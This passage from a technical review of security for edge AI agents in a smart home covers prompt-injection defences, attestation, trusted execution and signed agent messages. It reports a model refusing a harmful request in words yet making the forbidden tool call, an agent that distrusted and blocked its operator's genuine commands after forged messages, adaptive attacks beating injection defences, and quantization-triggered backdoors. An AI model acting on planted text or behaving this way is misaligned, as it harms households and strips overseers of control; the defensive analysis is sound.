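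MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the second run makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The adaptive search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without using information about how MELON worked. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time, using text that told the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising a file.

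*MINE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a filter that removes suspicious passages and keeps the surrounding text. Its developers used their full knowledge of the filter to design an attack that placed two relevant-looking passages at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one question-answering set and 23.20% on another. However, a single attack design is a weaker test than a search that keeps revising its attempts. The test also measured only wrong answers, and an agent with tools can do more damage than giving a wrong answer.

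### Output filters

An output filter checks what the model produces before anyone receives it. Liu and colleagues cite a version that cut attack success to nearly zero by having a language model review the answer. But the reviewing model is also vulnerable to hostile text.

Ordinary code can do better when it checks for something specific. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an attacker that tried to extract secrets from the model, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with only their default safety settings, leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked everything.

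A filter on outgoing messages suits an edge agent well because it needs almost no memory and can search every message for the door code or WiFi password. It is much less useful for facts that can be phrased in many ways, such as when the family will be on holiday. The filter also has to cover tool calls. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which models refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

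### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

The defences described so far try to stop the model from following planted text, or catch the result. Other designs assume that a model will sometimes follow such text, and keep the text away from the component that chooses actions. The best known is CaMeL, from 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before every tool call.

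Suppose the owner asks when her parcel will arrive. The planning model writes a program that opens the delivery page, gets the date and shows it to her. The reading model then processes the page, including the planted request to open the door. It might return a wrong date, but the program has no step that operates the lock.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. Later designs use related ideas. FIDES uses labels to track which data is untrusted or secret, and checks them before sensitive actions. IPIGuard plans the tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted, then restricts the agent to that plan. Progent leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against written permissions.

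Most of the evidence for these designs comes from fixed attacks, as did the evidence that gave older defences their good reputation. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the size range that edge devices use, but they ran the test on a data-centre processor. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used a single attack template and a weak model, so a more determined attacker might do better.

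Separation also has limits that more testing won't remove. If the owner asks the agent to follow the courier's instructions, the plan has to depend on the courier's text. Information can also leak indirectly through the program's behaviour, as CaMeL's developers showed. Separation also depends on correct labels. These systems normally treat the user's input as trusted, so if the system mistakes a voice on television for the owner's, every later check enforces the wrong label. Wang and colleagues note that existing controls on actions rarely take the speaker's identity or intended listener into account. In a house that takes spoken commands, this gap may matter more than any weakness in the interpreter.

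### What repeated attempts do to a filter

Suppose a filter stops 95% of injection attempts and an attacker makes 50. If each attempt has the same 5% chance of getting through and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds in passing the filter is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or about 92%.

If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, a filter that has a 97% chance of stopping each one would still leave a 78% chance that at least one gets through. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

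The 92% figure rests on the strong assumption that the 50 attempts are independent. If the attacker sends the same sentence 50 times to a filter that always classifies it the same way, the chance of getting through stays at 5%. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance could be higher than 92%.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, put the success rate of adaptive attacks in coding tasks at 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The formula for independent attempts, with a 4.7% chance of success each, predicts about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Repetition helped the attacker a lot, but less than predicted, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

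### Memory and delay

The table gives the extra resources that each defence needs. The memory figures are estimates based on 16 bits per parameter.

| Defence | Memory | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | No extra | No extra on the device |
| Prompt sandwiching | Almost none | 0.39 to 3.66 seconds in total per item with a 70-billion-parameter model |
| BERT-sized classifier | About 220 MB | One pass per 512 tokens, so several for a long web page |
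| MELON | Little, if both runs share a model | Roughly one more run of the agent |
| *MINE* | About 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model used in the test | 0.47 to 0.78 seconds in total per item with that model |
| Output filter in code | Almost none | The wait for a complete answer |
| CaMeL | Little, if one model does both jobs | About 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens |

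None of these timings was measured on a phone or gateway. The 70-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on any machine in the house, and a slow local model could make the delay from CaMeL's extra tokens very noticeable. A BERT-sized classifier would fit easily in the gateway's 16 GB, but its speed there still needs to be measured. Liu and colleagues consider comprehensive adversarial training impractical at the edge, but this is a limited obstacle because the developer can train the model elsewhere and the device only has to run it.

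### What compression changes

Designers compress models to fit them on small devices. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, pruning removes parameters, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is all the memory the gateway has, but about 4 GB at 4 bits.

Compressing a model can change its security behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which an attacker prepares a model that passes inspection at full precision but misbehaves once quantized, because the rounding activates a hidden behaviour. Two defences, EFRAP and QuantGuard, alter the rounding to prevent this, but there has been little testing on complete audio agents.

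That is deliberate sabotage, so it doesn't show whether ordinary compression weakens refusals or resistance to injection in a model that hasn't been tampered with. Wang and colleagues don't report rates for the same model before and after quantization, pruning or distillation. The results for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B can't isolate the effect of compression, because these are different models rather than compressed and uncompressed versions of one. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that compression is either harmful or harmless.

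Testers can check whether compression has weakened a model's defences by running the same harmful requests and injections on the original and compressed versions, and by counting how often each refuses legitimate requests. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, they need about 430 independent attempts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 10%. They should develop adaptive attacks afresh on the compressed model. Text tuned to the original may fail on the compressed version simply because the two differ, which would make compression look safer than it is. Personalising the model on the device can change its behaviour again, so the test should be repeated afterwards.

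### Which checks belong on the device

A check should run on the device if it needs the raw signal, if sending the input elsewhere would expose private data, or if it takes little enough compute to run before every action.

Comparing how loud a sound is at several microphones can reveal an ultrasonic command, and another detector can judge whether speech was addressed to the device. Both checks should run on the device because they need the original audio, which the household may not want to send to a cloud provider. The device should also label each input with its source on arrival, since the source is difficult to reconstruct later. Output filters in code and fixed rules for tool calls need little enough computation to run every time. So do limits on the length of inputs and answers, which stop crafted speech or text from tying up the processor and draining the battery. Adding a small classifier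 is reasonable on the gateway, but on the phone it depends on how much memory and battery the classifier uses when measured.

Slower checks can run on the Mac mini or in the cloud if nothing irreversible happens before they finish. For example, a large model can screen an email before the agent saves it to long-term memory, and developers can search for new attacks on the compressed model before each release.

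Unlocking the front door falls between these cases. The device can apply its own rules first and then ask a larger model to review the request and the text that led to it. A delay of a second or two is acceptable, as long as the door stays locked until the answer arrives. The gateway must treat a missing answer as a refusal, or an attacker could skip the review by cutting the connection.

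## Protecting the device and proving what runs on it

Input filters and review rules run as software on a phone or gateway, so someone with physical access to the device may be able to remove them.

### What a thief can take or change

A thief can copy what is on a device, or change it and put the device back. Changes are harder to notice, because the agents keep working. An edge agent offers several targets:

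- Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, cite an earlier study which found that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected. Other apps encrypt the file, but the decrypted weights are still in memory while the model runs. Secrecy matters little for a model that anyone can download, but a thief could swap it for a copy with a hidden behaviour.
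- Adapters are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. An adapter trained on a family's conversations may reproduce parts of them. Adding noise during training, a method called differential privacy, limits how much any one conversation can affect the result.
- Stored conversations and notes show when people are at home. A thief who edits them can also plant instructions for the agent to read later.
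- Keys and passwords let the thief act as the agent from another machine.
- Software includes the operating system and the agent runtime, but also the agent's written instructions and its list of tools.

The three agents in the house use cloud models, so a thief would find few model weights there. The credentials for the model providers, the private network and the broker are worth more to a thief than the weights.

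Encrypted storage protects some devices better than others. A phone can wait for the owner's passcode before it decrypts anything, but a gateway has to restart by itself after a power cut, so its hardware usually releases the storage key automatically if the startup software hasn't changed. The disk is unreadable if someone removes it from the gateway. If they take the whole gateway, it will still decrypt the disk when it starts, and they then have to get past the login or read the memory to reach the data.

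### Secure boot, signed updates and hardware keys

Secure boot stops a device from starting altered software. The processor holds a public key, or a hash of one, that nobody can change after manufacture. (A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes if the data changes.) The processor's first code uses the key to check the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this chain to the program that runs the language model. A small, protected operating system checks the device maker's signature on that program before loading it.

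The chain covers only what the designer puts in it. If it ends at the operating system, a thief can still replace the weights, the adapter or the agent's instructions, so the designer should add a signed list of their hashes. Secure boot also checks software only as it starts. Wu and colleagues assume that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is sound at startup but that an attacker may take it over later. Assuming a later takeover is reasonable because the kernel has 40 million lines of code and, by the count they cite, 9,756 reported vulnerabilities.

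Updates need the same signature check, plus protection against rollback. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it. The device should keep the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that only goes up, and refuse anything older. It should raise the counter only after the new version has started successfully, because otherwise a faulty update could leave the gateway with no version it can run.

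Hardware key storage generates a private key inside a protected component and never releases it. On a phone, this component may be part of the main processor or a separate security chip, and on a PC such as the gateway, it is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The agent runtime sends data to the component and gets back a signature. Malware on the gateway can still request signatures while it runs, but it can't copy the key to another machine.

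### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation lets one machine check what another is running. Suppose the Mac mini runs the verifier, the program that evaluates the evidence, and the gateway needs a credential before it can operate the lock.

1. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number *n* that it has never used before. Without it, an attacker could record good evidence today and replay it after altering the software.
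2. The gateway provides a measurement of its software. During startup, each program hashes the next item before running it and adds the result to a register in the TPM. If *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th item, *H* the hash function and ‖ the joining of two strings, the register changes as follows: *R*ᵢ = *H*(*R*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*c*ᵢ)). The final value *R* depends on every item and on their order. Software can add to the register but can't reset it without a restart, so a malicious program can't erase the hash that its predecessor took of it.
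3. The gateway creates a key pair for the agent, and the TPM signs *n*, *R* and the new public key *p*. It does this with an attestation key, which a certificate from the chip's maker links to genuine hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and *n*. It then compares *R* with a reference value that the developer calculated from the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the verifier issues a short-lived credential. This is a signed certificate with the agent's name, the device, the software version, the key *p* and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away.

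The credential ties the gateway agent to one Intel NUC and one software version. Other agents only need to check the certificate and confirm that the sender holds the matching private key. The agent can sign messages with that key, and the policy engine can attach permissions to the name. A thief who copies the agent's notes and instructions to a laptop gets no certificate. An attacker who alters the runtime and restarts the gateway changes *R*, so the next renewal fails. The old certificate remains valid until it expires, which takes five minutes on average if certificates last ten minutes and the attack comes at a random moment.

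Liu and colleagues also recommend a key pair and certificate for every agent, partly to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many agents. Keys alone don't prevent this, because anyone can generate thousands of them. Attestation makes the attack expensive if the verifier also limits how many agents each device can register, because the attacker then needs many genuine chips.

Reference values take work to maintain. Every update to the operating system, the runtime or the agent's instructions produces a new *R*, and the verifier must have the new value before the gateway restarts, or a routine update will lock the gateway out. A single value also doesn't show what changed. Devices therefore often send a list of the separate hashes, which the verifier can check against *R* and then examine one by one.

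The Mac mini is a harder problem because it hosts both the verifier and the broker. An attacker who controls it can issue a certificate to anything. The phone could check the Mac mini, or the maker could run a verifier outside the house, but with an outside verifier, certificate renewals would depend on the internet connection.

### What attestation can't show

Attestation doesn't detect prompt injection. When the phone agent reads the delivery page with the planted request, its operating system, runtime and instructions stay the same, so *R* does too. Even if the measurement covered the page's text, the developer couldn't have calculated a reference value for a page nobody had seen yet.

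A stolen phone with unaltered software also passes attestation, which identifies the device. The owner still has to report the theft so that the verifier stops renewing the phone's certificate.

A matching hash shows that the gateway loaded the approved model file, but that file may contain a backdoor. The hash also doesn't cover a model that runs elsewhere. In the house, the gateway could prove which version of OpenClaw it runs, but its model is in a data centre, where the provider could replace it without changing *R*.

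The register records programs as they load, so it can also miss attacks on software that is already running. Measuring the software repeatedly can narrow this gap. Wu and colleagues' system rechecks the hash of one critical component each time it switches its protection back on, which takes 2.83 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues cite a design that keeps checking a model's container while it runs on an Intel server.

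### Running a model in a protected part of the processor

A trusted execution environment can protect a model even from an operating system that an attacker controls. Most phones and many embedded boards have TrustZone, Arm's version. It divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs a small operating system and a few trusted programs. The hardware prevents the normal world from reading the secure world's memory.

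TrustZone suits small jobs such as storing keys, but language models need much more memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter needs about 8 GB, and TrustZone can protect only a few memory regions, each an unbroken block. On a 16 GB board with half its memory in use, Wu and colleagues found that freeing an unbroken 8 GB took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. Current devices also assign the neural processing unit (NPU), which speeds up model arithmetic, to the normal world. Without the NPU, processing a 128-token prompt took 30.06 seconds instead of 1.94.

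TZ-LLM keeps TrustZone's contiguous memory regions but hides much of the delay by allocating memory for later layers of the model, loading them from storage and decrypting them while the processor computes the current layer. To share the NPU, it puts a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world and leaves scheduling to the full driver outside.

FlexServe protects memory in small pages that can be anywhere in memory. A monitor program beneath the normal operating system removes those pages from the table the operating system uses to find memory. The operating system can still request pages back when other apps need them. The secure world then selects which pages to release, encrypts any conversation data in them, and wipes them.

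Wang, Shi and colleagues rejected page tables of this kind. In their tests, the extra table slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. It also doesn't stop other hardware from reading memory directly unless the monitor supervises that hardware too. FlexServe's monitor does this, and it switches the extra table off when no protected model is running. Its protection depends on about 4,500 lines of highly privileged code being correct.

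### Measured overheads

| System | Hardware | Models | Cost compared with an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TZ-LLM* | Orange Pi 5 Plus, 16 GB, with NPU | 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, 8-bit | First token 5.2% to 28.3% later; later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| Wu and colleagues | NanoPC-T6, 16 GB, with NPU | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, 8-bit | Later tokens 0.57% to 6.29% slower, 3.01% on average |
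| Test cited by Liu and colleagues | Intel server processors with SGX or TDX | Not given in the survey | Under 10% |

These figures are less comparable than they look. TZ-LLM's first-token result uses a baseline that also loads the model from storage for each request. Compared with a model already in memory, the overhead reached 8.5 times for short prompts but was only 13.0% to 18.9% for 512-token prompts. The main result in Wu and colleagues' abstract is a first token that arrives 10.05 times sooner than with a slow way of using TrustZone, so it does not measure the overhead of protection.

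Liu and colleagues call trusted execution environments impractical at the edge because of limited resources. That now looks too pessimistic for boards with 16 GB of memory and an NPU, and the low overhead that *AgenTEE* reports on Arm supports this view. But the evidence is narrow, because both TrustZone systems come from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and both teams measured inference on development boards, not phones on sale. Phone makers also control what goes into the secure world, so users can't simply install an agent framework there themselves.

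### Whom the protection serves

TZ-LLM is designed to protect the model owner's weights from theft, including by a "curious user" who holds the phone. That is a legitimate commercial goal, but it doesn't protect the user against intruders.

FlexServe is designed to protect prompts and answers as well as the model's weights, but it protects prompts and answers only if the program that sends the prompt also runs in the secure world. If the agent runtime is in the normal world, an attacker who controls the operating system still can't read the weights, but can read the owner's request before it reaches the model or change the answer "leave the door locked" on its way back.

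As a partial remedy, Wu and colleagues' system signs a proof containing hashes of the request and the response, and another device can check that proof. The lock's enforcement point could therefore refuse any command that doesn't match a signed response. This would catch an altered response but not an altered request, because the proof shows that the model answered a particular request, not that the owner made it. Moving the whole agent runtime into a protected environment would prevent more of this tampering, but everyone would have to trust more code.

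### Phones, servers and known attacks

Intel's TDX, a feature of server processors, isolates a complete virtual machine and encrypts its memory. An operator can run the model, the runtime and their operating system inside it with little change to any of them. TrustZone, by contrast, has one secure world for all trusted programs and doesn't encrypt memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hardware for confidential virtual machines was not yet available on mobile devices. The gateway in the house has an Intel processor, but not a server model with TDX.

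Without memory encryption, a stolen device is vulnerable to a cold-boot attack, in which the thief cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. Wang, Shi and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model because TrustZone can't prevent it, and Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks in general. Both groups also exclude denial of service and side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that reveal secret data. TZ-LLM adds two side channels, since the normal world can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. Its developers expect these to reveal the model's structure but not its weights. The protection measured on phones and boards therefore covers malicious software but not a thief with laboratory equipment.

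Flaws in the code around the hardware can be just as serious. In 2022, Alon Shakevsky, Eyal Ronen and Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University showed that an attacker in control of the operating system could extract supposedly hardware-protected keys from several generations of Samsung Galaxy phones. The attack exploited a flaw in how Samsung's secure-world code encrypted the keys. Samsung released patches, but affected phones that haven't installed them remain vulnerable.

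Memory encryption on servers has limits too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including attestation keys that let an attacker sign false evidence about any software. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

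That answer makes some sense for a guarded data centre. For a gateway in a hallway, it means the owner needs a locked cabinet and the verifier must be able to reject one device's attestation key without replacing the keys of other devices. It is also a reason not to store any secret on the gateway that would give access to other houses.

### Keeping requests apart on one device

Several agents may share one local model, and what one agent sends to it should not reach another. The main risk is the key-value cache, which is sensitive because it encodes the conversation. The model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens there so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache can be large. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 800 KB per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or up to 1.6 GB for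 one request.

Kwon and colleagues designed PagedAttention to waste less memory and process more requests at once. It divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as needed. They claim near-zero waste and two to four times the throughput. Liu and colleagues list it as a zero-trust measure that ensures "complete isolation between requests", but it shares blocks between requests on purpose. If two prompts begin with the same text, both can use one stored copy. When a request needs to write to a shared block, the system gives it a separate copy first. This stops one request from corrupting another's cache, but its purpose is to make sharing possible.

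Sharing a cache between users can leak information, because a prompt gets its first token sooner if it begins with a passage already cached from someone else's prompt. An attacker could guess the start of another user's prompt, measure the delay, and extend the guess whenever the first token comes quickly. PromptPeek, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, exploits this kind of sharing to reconstruct other users' prompts. vLLM, the serving program built on PagedAttention, now has an optional setting that restricts cache reuse to requests carrying the same secret value.

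Liu and colleagues also credit a later method, vAttention, with hardware-level isolation. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a way to manage memory without PagedAttention and compares the two on speed. The method uses the graphics processor's virtual memory functions to arrange one program's memory, which doesn't give each request its own protected area. A third method, BlockLLM, splits models into blocks that several customers can use. Liu and colleagues cite no leakage test for any of the three. These methods may be good ways to run a model, but a designer shouldn't count them as security controls.

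FlexServe protects the cache from the operating system, but it also keeps old caches to speed up later requests. Wu and colleagues' security analysis focuses on an attacker who controls the kernel, not on one app that spies on another through timing.

The safest arrangement in the house is to give each agent its own cache and share only text that isn't secret, such as standard instructions. The overhead should be modest with three agents, though nobody has measured it on this hardware. Testers can put a made-up door code into one agent's conversation, then try to recover it from another agent by asking for it, looking for leftover memory and timing guesses. They should repeat the test after a crash, when the program may not have wiped its memory properly.

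### Short-lived instances

An instance is one running copy of an agent. A short-lived instance starts clean, does one task and ends, and the runtime then erases its conversation, cache and credential. This also removes any planted instruction that affected only that conversation. The credential can simply have the same lifetime as the task.

Liu and colleagues put two different methods under this heading. Serverless computing fits the description because it starts a program for each request and stops it afterwards. Self-destructing models lose performance when someone retrains them for a harmful task. That might hinder someone who has stolen the weights, but it doesn't erase anything when a task ends.

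Starting from scratch is slow on a small device. On Wu and colleagues' board, reading 8 GB from storage took 3.27 seconds and decrypting it took another 1.32, although the system can overlap the two. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that a simple restart in the secure world added 11.6 seconds before the first token from an 8-billion-parameter model, which is too long for a command such as turning on a lamp. The runtime can avoid most of the delay by keeping the weights in memory, shared by every instance and read-only, and replacing only the conversation and the cache.

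A clean start doesn't remove anything that the agent saved elsewhere, such as a planted request in the shared calendar.

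## Securing messages between agents

A gateway running exactly the software its developer approved can still carry out a plausible command from an attacker. Before acting on a command, it must check who wrote it, whether anyone has altered it, whether it was meant for this gateway, and whether it is a replay of an earlier command.

### MQTT and the encrypted tunnel

Zhan and colleagues used MQTT because their smart-home equipment already used it, not for its security. A sensor might publish its readings under a topic such as "hall/temperature". Each agent also has an inbox topic for commands. A mirror topic carries copies of the messages to the messaging app Telegram, where a person can watch them.

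The private network's encrypted tunnel confirms which machine is at each end of a connection, but not which program wrote a message, so a malicious add-on running on the gateway can use the tunnel as easily as the gateway agent can. The broker makes the author even harder to identify, because every message reaches the gateway from the Mac mini, whoever wrote it. Only the sender's name inside the message indicates who wrote it, and the sender can write any name there.

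TLS, the encryption that websites use, has the same limit. With mutual TLS, both ends of a connection present certificates, so the broker can identify the client. But the gateway can still verify only that the message came from the broker.

### What the broker accepted

Zhan and colleagues first audited 100 ordinary commands covering five types of action. Every command had all the expected fields, from the sender's name to the details of the action, because all the agents cooperated. The researchers then tried four kinds of forgery:

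- a message with no sender, which produces a command that nobody can trace
- a message with a false sender, which lets a rogue agent frame another one
- a copy of an earlier command, which runs the command again
- a message published directly to a safety-critical topic, which bypasses the agents' own decisions

The broker accepted all four forgeries. The paper reports only whether each one was accepted, not a success rate, which is reasonable because a broker with no rule against a message will accept it every time. A rogue program can also publish to an agent's inbox without sending a copy to the mirror topic, so the person watching on Telegram would not see the message.

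### Checking one unlock command

The remedy starts with a separate key pair for each agent, with the private key in protected hardware where possible. The agent uses its private key to sign an envelope that contains everything the recipient needs to check. Suppose the orchestrating agent wants the gateway to unlock the front door. Its message *m* contains:

- sender: orchestrating agent
- recipient: gateway agent
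- command: unlock front door
- counter: 4182
- expiry time: 18:04:10

The agent computes the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *C*(*m*)), where *k* is its private key and *C* puts the message into a standard form. The message then has to pass these checks in order:

| Check | Why the genuine message passes | Forgery that the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Broker: may this client publish to this topic? | The orchestrating agent may write to the gateway's inbox | An unauthorised program publishes to the inbox or to a safety topic |
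| Gateway: is there a sender with a valid certificate? | The certificate is current | A command has no sender |
| Gateway: does the signature match the sender's public key and the message? | The orchestrating agent signed this exact command | An attacker uses a false name, or changes "lock" to "unlock" |
| Gateway: is this the right recipient? | The message names the gateway agent | An attacker copies a command for the garage to the house |
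| Gateway: is the counter higher than the last one from this sender? | The last was 4181 | An attacker replays a command that the gateway has already carried out |
| Gateway: has the message expired? | It arrives at 18:04:01 | An attacker holds back a command and releases it after the owner has left |

The counter lets the gateway reject repeated commands, whether an attacker replays them or MQTT delivers them twice, as one of its delivery settings allows. If an attacker in control of the broker delays a command instead, the gateway has not seen its counter before, so only the expiry time lets the gateway reject it. The gateway should save the last counter to permanent storage so that it can still recognize repeated commands after a restart.

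Expiry times depend on accurate clocks, and a small device may lose the correct time in a power cut. The gateway can instead send the orchestrating agent a nonce, a fresh random number like the challenge in attestation, and accept the command only if the signed message contains it. This adds an exchange of messages before each command, so it makes more sense for a lock than for a lamp.

Zhan and colleagues recommend that the broker verify signatures. The recipient should verify them too, because otherwise whoever takes over the Mac mini can still forge commands.

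### What the signature should cover

Two programs can write the same message with its fields in a different order, and a signature over the raw text will then fail verification. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) measured this problem for services that pass a model's output to an agent and can alter it. The study tested signatures covering different parts of the output in 439 tampering cases. Signing only the fields that trigger an action, arranged in a standard order, caught all the tampered messages and rejected no legitimate ones. Signing the surrounding prose as well caused messages to be rejected whenever a service had merely reformatted that prose.

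That result suits commands with fixed fields, such as "unlock" and "front door", better than messages between agents, because agents can also act on free text. If the orchestrating agent includes the note "leave it unlocked until six" in its message, the signature has to cover the note too.

### Topic permissions

Signatures don't stop anyone from reading messages, so each agent in the house should be able to read only its own inbox. The orchestrating agent could write to the gateway's inbox, while the phone agent could write only to the orchestrating agent's. A monitoring program with permission to read every inbox would see messages that senders had not copied to the mirror topic.

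The DJI Romo case shows what happens without such rules. Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer who found the flaw, used the credential for his own vacuum, although Zhan and colleagues describe the case as one of compromised credentials. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's broker had no access controls on topics, so any authenticated client could subscribe to everyone's messages with a wildcard, which matches many topics at once. Fortune (2026) reports that Azdoufal could view live camera feeds, turn on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes in 24 countries. Signed messages would not have kept him from the camera feeds, because he didn't need to forge any messages to view them.

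### Encryption and signatures need different keys

Liu and colleagues propose a gateway in the cloud that carries all messages between models and blocks any exchange its policy doesn't allow. In their design, the sender encrypts each message with its own public key and the recipient decrypts it with a private key. This can't work as described, because only the sender's private key can decrypt such a message. The recipient would need a copy of that key, which would also let it sign commands in the sender's name.

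To keep a message confidential, the sender should use the recipient's public key. In practice, the sender encrypts the message with a temporary key, which is faster than public-key encryption, and uses the public key only to protect the temporary key. To prove authorship, the sender signs the message with its own private key, and anyone with the sender's public key can check the signature. Encryption doesn't prove authorship, because an attacker can also get the public key of a recipient, such as a gateway, and encrypt a false "unlock" command with it.

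The sender should sign the message, including the recipient's name, before encrypting it. Without that name, a dishonest recipient could decrypt a signed command, encrypt it again for another agent and pass it on with the original signature intact. For an unlock command, the signature matters more than secrecy. Encryption matters more for camera images and private conversations, although it prevents the broker from filtering their content.

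### What these measures cost

Zhan and colleagues did not implement or test message signing, replay protection or topic permissions. Other researchers have measured some of the overhead of these protections on small devices.

The overhead of encrypting the connection to the broker seems acceptable. *Atlas* (2026), a study of authentication between devices from different manufacturers, found that TLS added an average of 16 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, 10 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W and 24 on an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller common in smart-home devices. Processor load rose by 4.14% on the Pi 4. Memory is a tighter limit on the ESP32, which has about 520 KB. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) reports that setting up a TLS 1.3 connection takes about 42 KB. In the same study, a lighter encrypted protocol in ESPHome, a program for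 building smart-home devices, adds 23 bytes to each message and takes about 46 milliseconds to set up a connection.

Signing adds little delay on a phone or gateway but uses a lot of energy on a battery-powered sensor. *Energy-Aware Digital Signatures for Embedded Medical Devices* (2019) reports that Ed25519, a widely used signature method, took 132 microseconds to sign and 336 to verify on ordinary computer hardware. Together that is about 0.4% of the 117 milliseconds that a command takes in the house. On an 8-bit microcontroller, a 2,200 mAh battery held enough energy for only 14,235 Ed25519 signatures. A sensor that signed one reading a minute would drain the battery in just under ten days, even if it used no power for anything else.

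A sensor can instead use an HMAC, a short code that sender and recipient compute from the message and a shared secret key. *Securing Instrumented Environments over Content-Centric Networking* (2012) tested signed lighting commands and found that HMACs added negligible overhead on a low-power board, where creating a signature was relatively demanding. But the recipient can forge the sender's messages, since both have the same key. That is acceptable for a temperature sensor that reports to one gateway, but HMACs are a poor fit for commands that may need an audit later.

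Accessing a key in protected storage can take longer than calculating the signature. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), signing with a key in a simulated hardware security module took an average of 46 milliseconds for a single request and 168 milliseconds when 20 agents signed at once. Throughput levelled off at about 20 signatures a second. Three household agents are unlikely to reach that limit, but an extra 46 milliseconds would make a command about 40% slower, which the owner probably wouldn't notice. These figures come from separate systems and don't show how the complete set of checks would perform.

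### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that an agent sent a message, but not that the message reflects what the owner wanted. Every signature would be genuine in the attack through the delivery page. Yang and colleagues point out that a summary or translation can lose the origin and purpose of a request.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signing the requirements that one agent hands to another. Signing protected against tampering in transit, but errors made before signing accounted for all the remaining unsafe actions, a rate of 11.2 percentage points. The paper recommends including exact quotations from the original request in the message and having a program check them against that request. For high-stakes actions, the user should also check the list of requirements before the agent signs it.

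In the house example, the orchestrating agent would have to quote the owner's request to open the door. The owner asked only when her parcel would arrive, so the agent would have nothing to quote. A misled agent could invent a quotation, so the gateway would need to check it against the owner's original request, signed by an app or device outside the agents' control.

Ordinary code should make these comparisons where possible. The paper's deterministic checker took microseconds. When a language model made the decision instead, the system used about as many tokens as the complete signed version, and its violation rate under attack was 20.1 percentage points higher.

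### How forged messages locked out the operator

After the forgery tests, the orchestrating agent distrusted all MQTT traffic, including its operator's genuine commands. Zhan and colleagues call this induced trust erosion. An attacker could cause it deliberately by publishing obviously false messages. The attack requires only permission to publish, not control of any agent, and it leaves the owner unable to command the system.

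The agent's reaction was understandable, because genuine and forged commands looked the same. The operator couldn't reassure it over MQTT, since an attacker could have sent the same message. He had to use Telegram, which has its own accounts and doesn't depend on the house's broker. This was one incident with one model, so it doesn't show how often agents would react this way.

Signatures should make the attack harder if the gateway and the other machines check each message before it reaches the model. The runtime can then discard and log a forgery without passing its text to the model. If an attacker steals the phone agent's key, the other agents can reject that key and still accept commands from the operator. Nobody has tested whether this prevents the loss of trust.

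A separate recovery channel is still necessary because keys expire, clocks fail and brokers crash. It should use different credentials and, if possible, a different network. It also needs strong protection, since anyone who takes over the operator's Telegram account could make the agent accept forged messages. One precaution is to let the recovery channel replace keys and restore communication but not open doors. A physical button on the Mac mini would also work when the internet is down.

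### Network segmentation

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and limits which machines can connect across them. Liu and colleagues include it among their zero-trust principles. In the house, the lock, lights and camera could be in a zone that only the gateway can reach.

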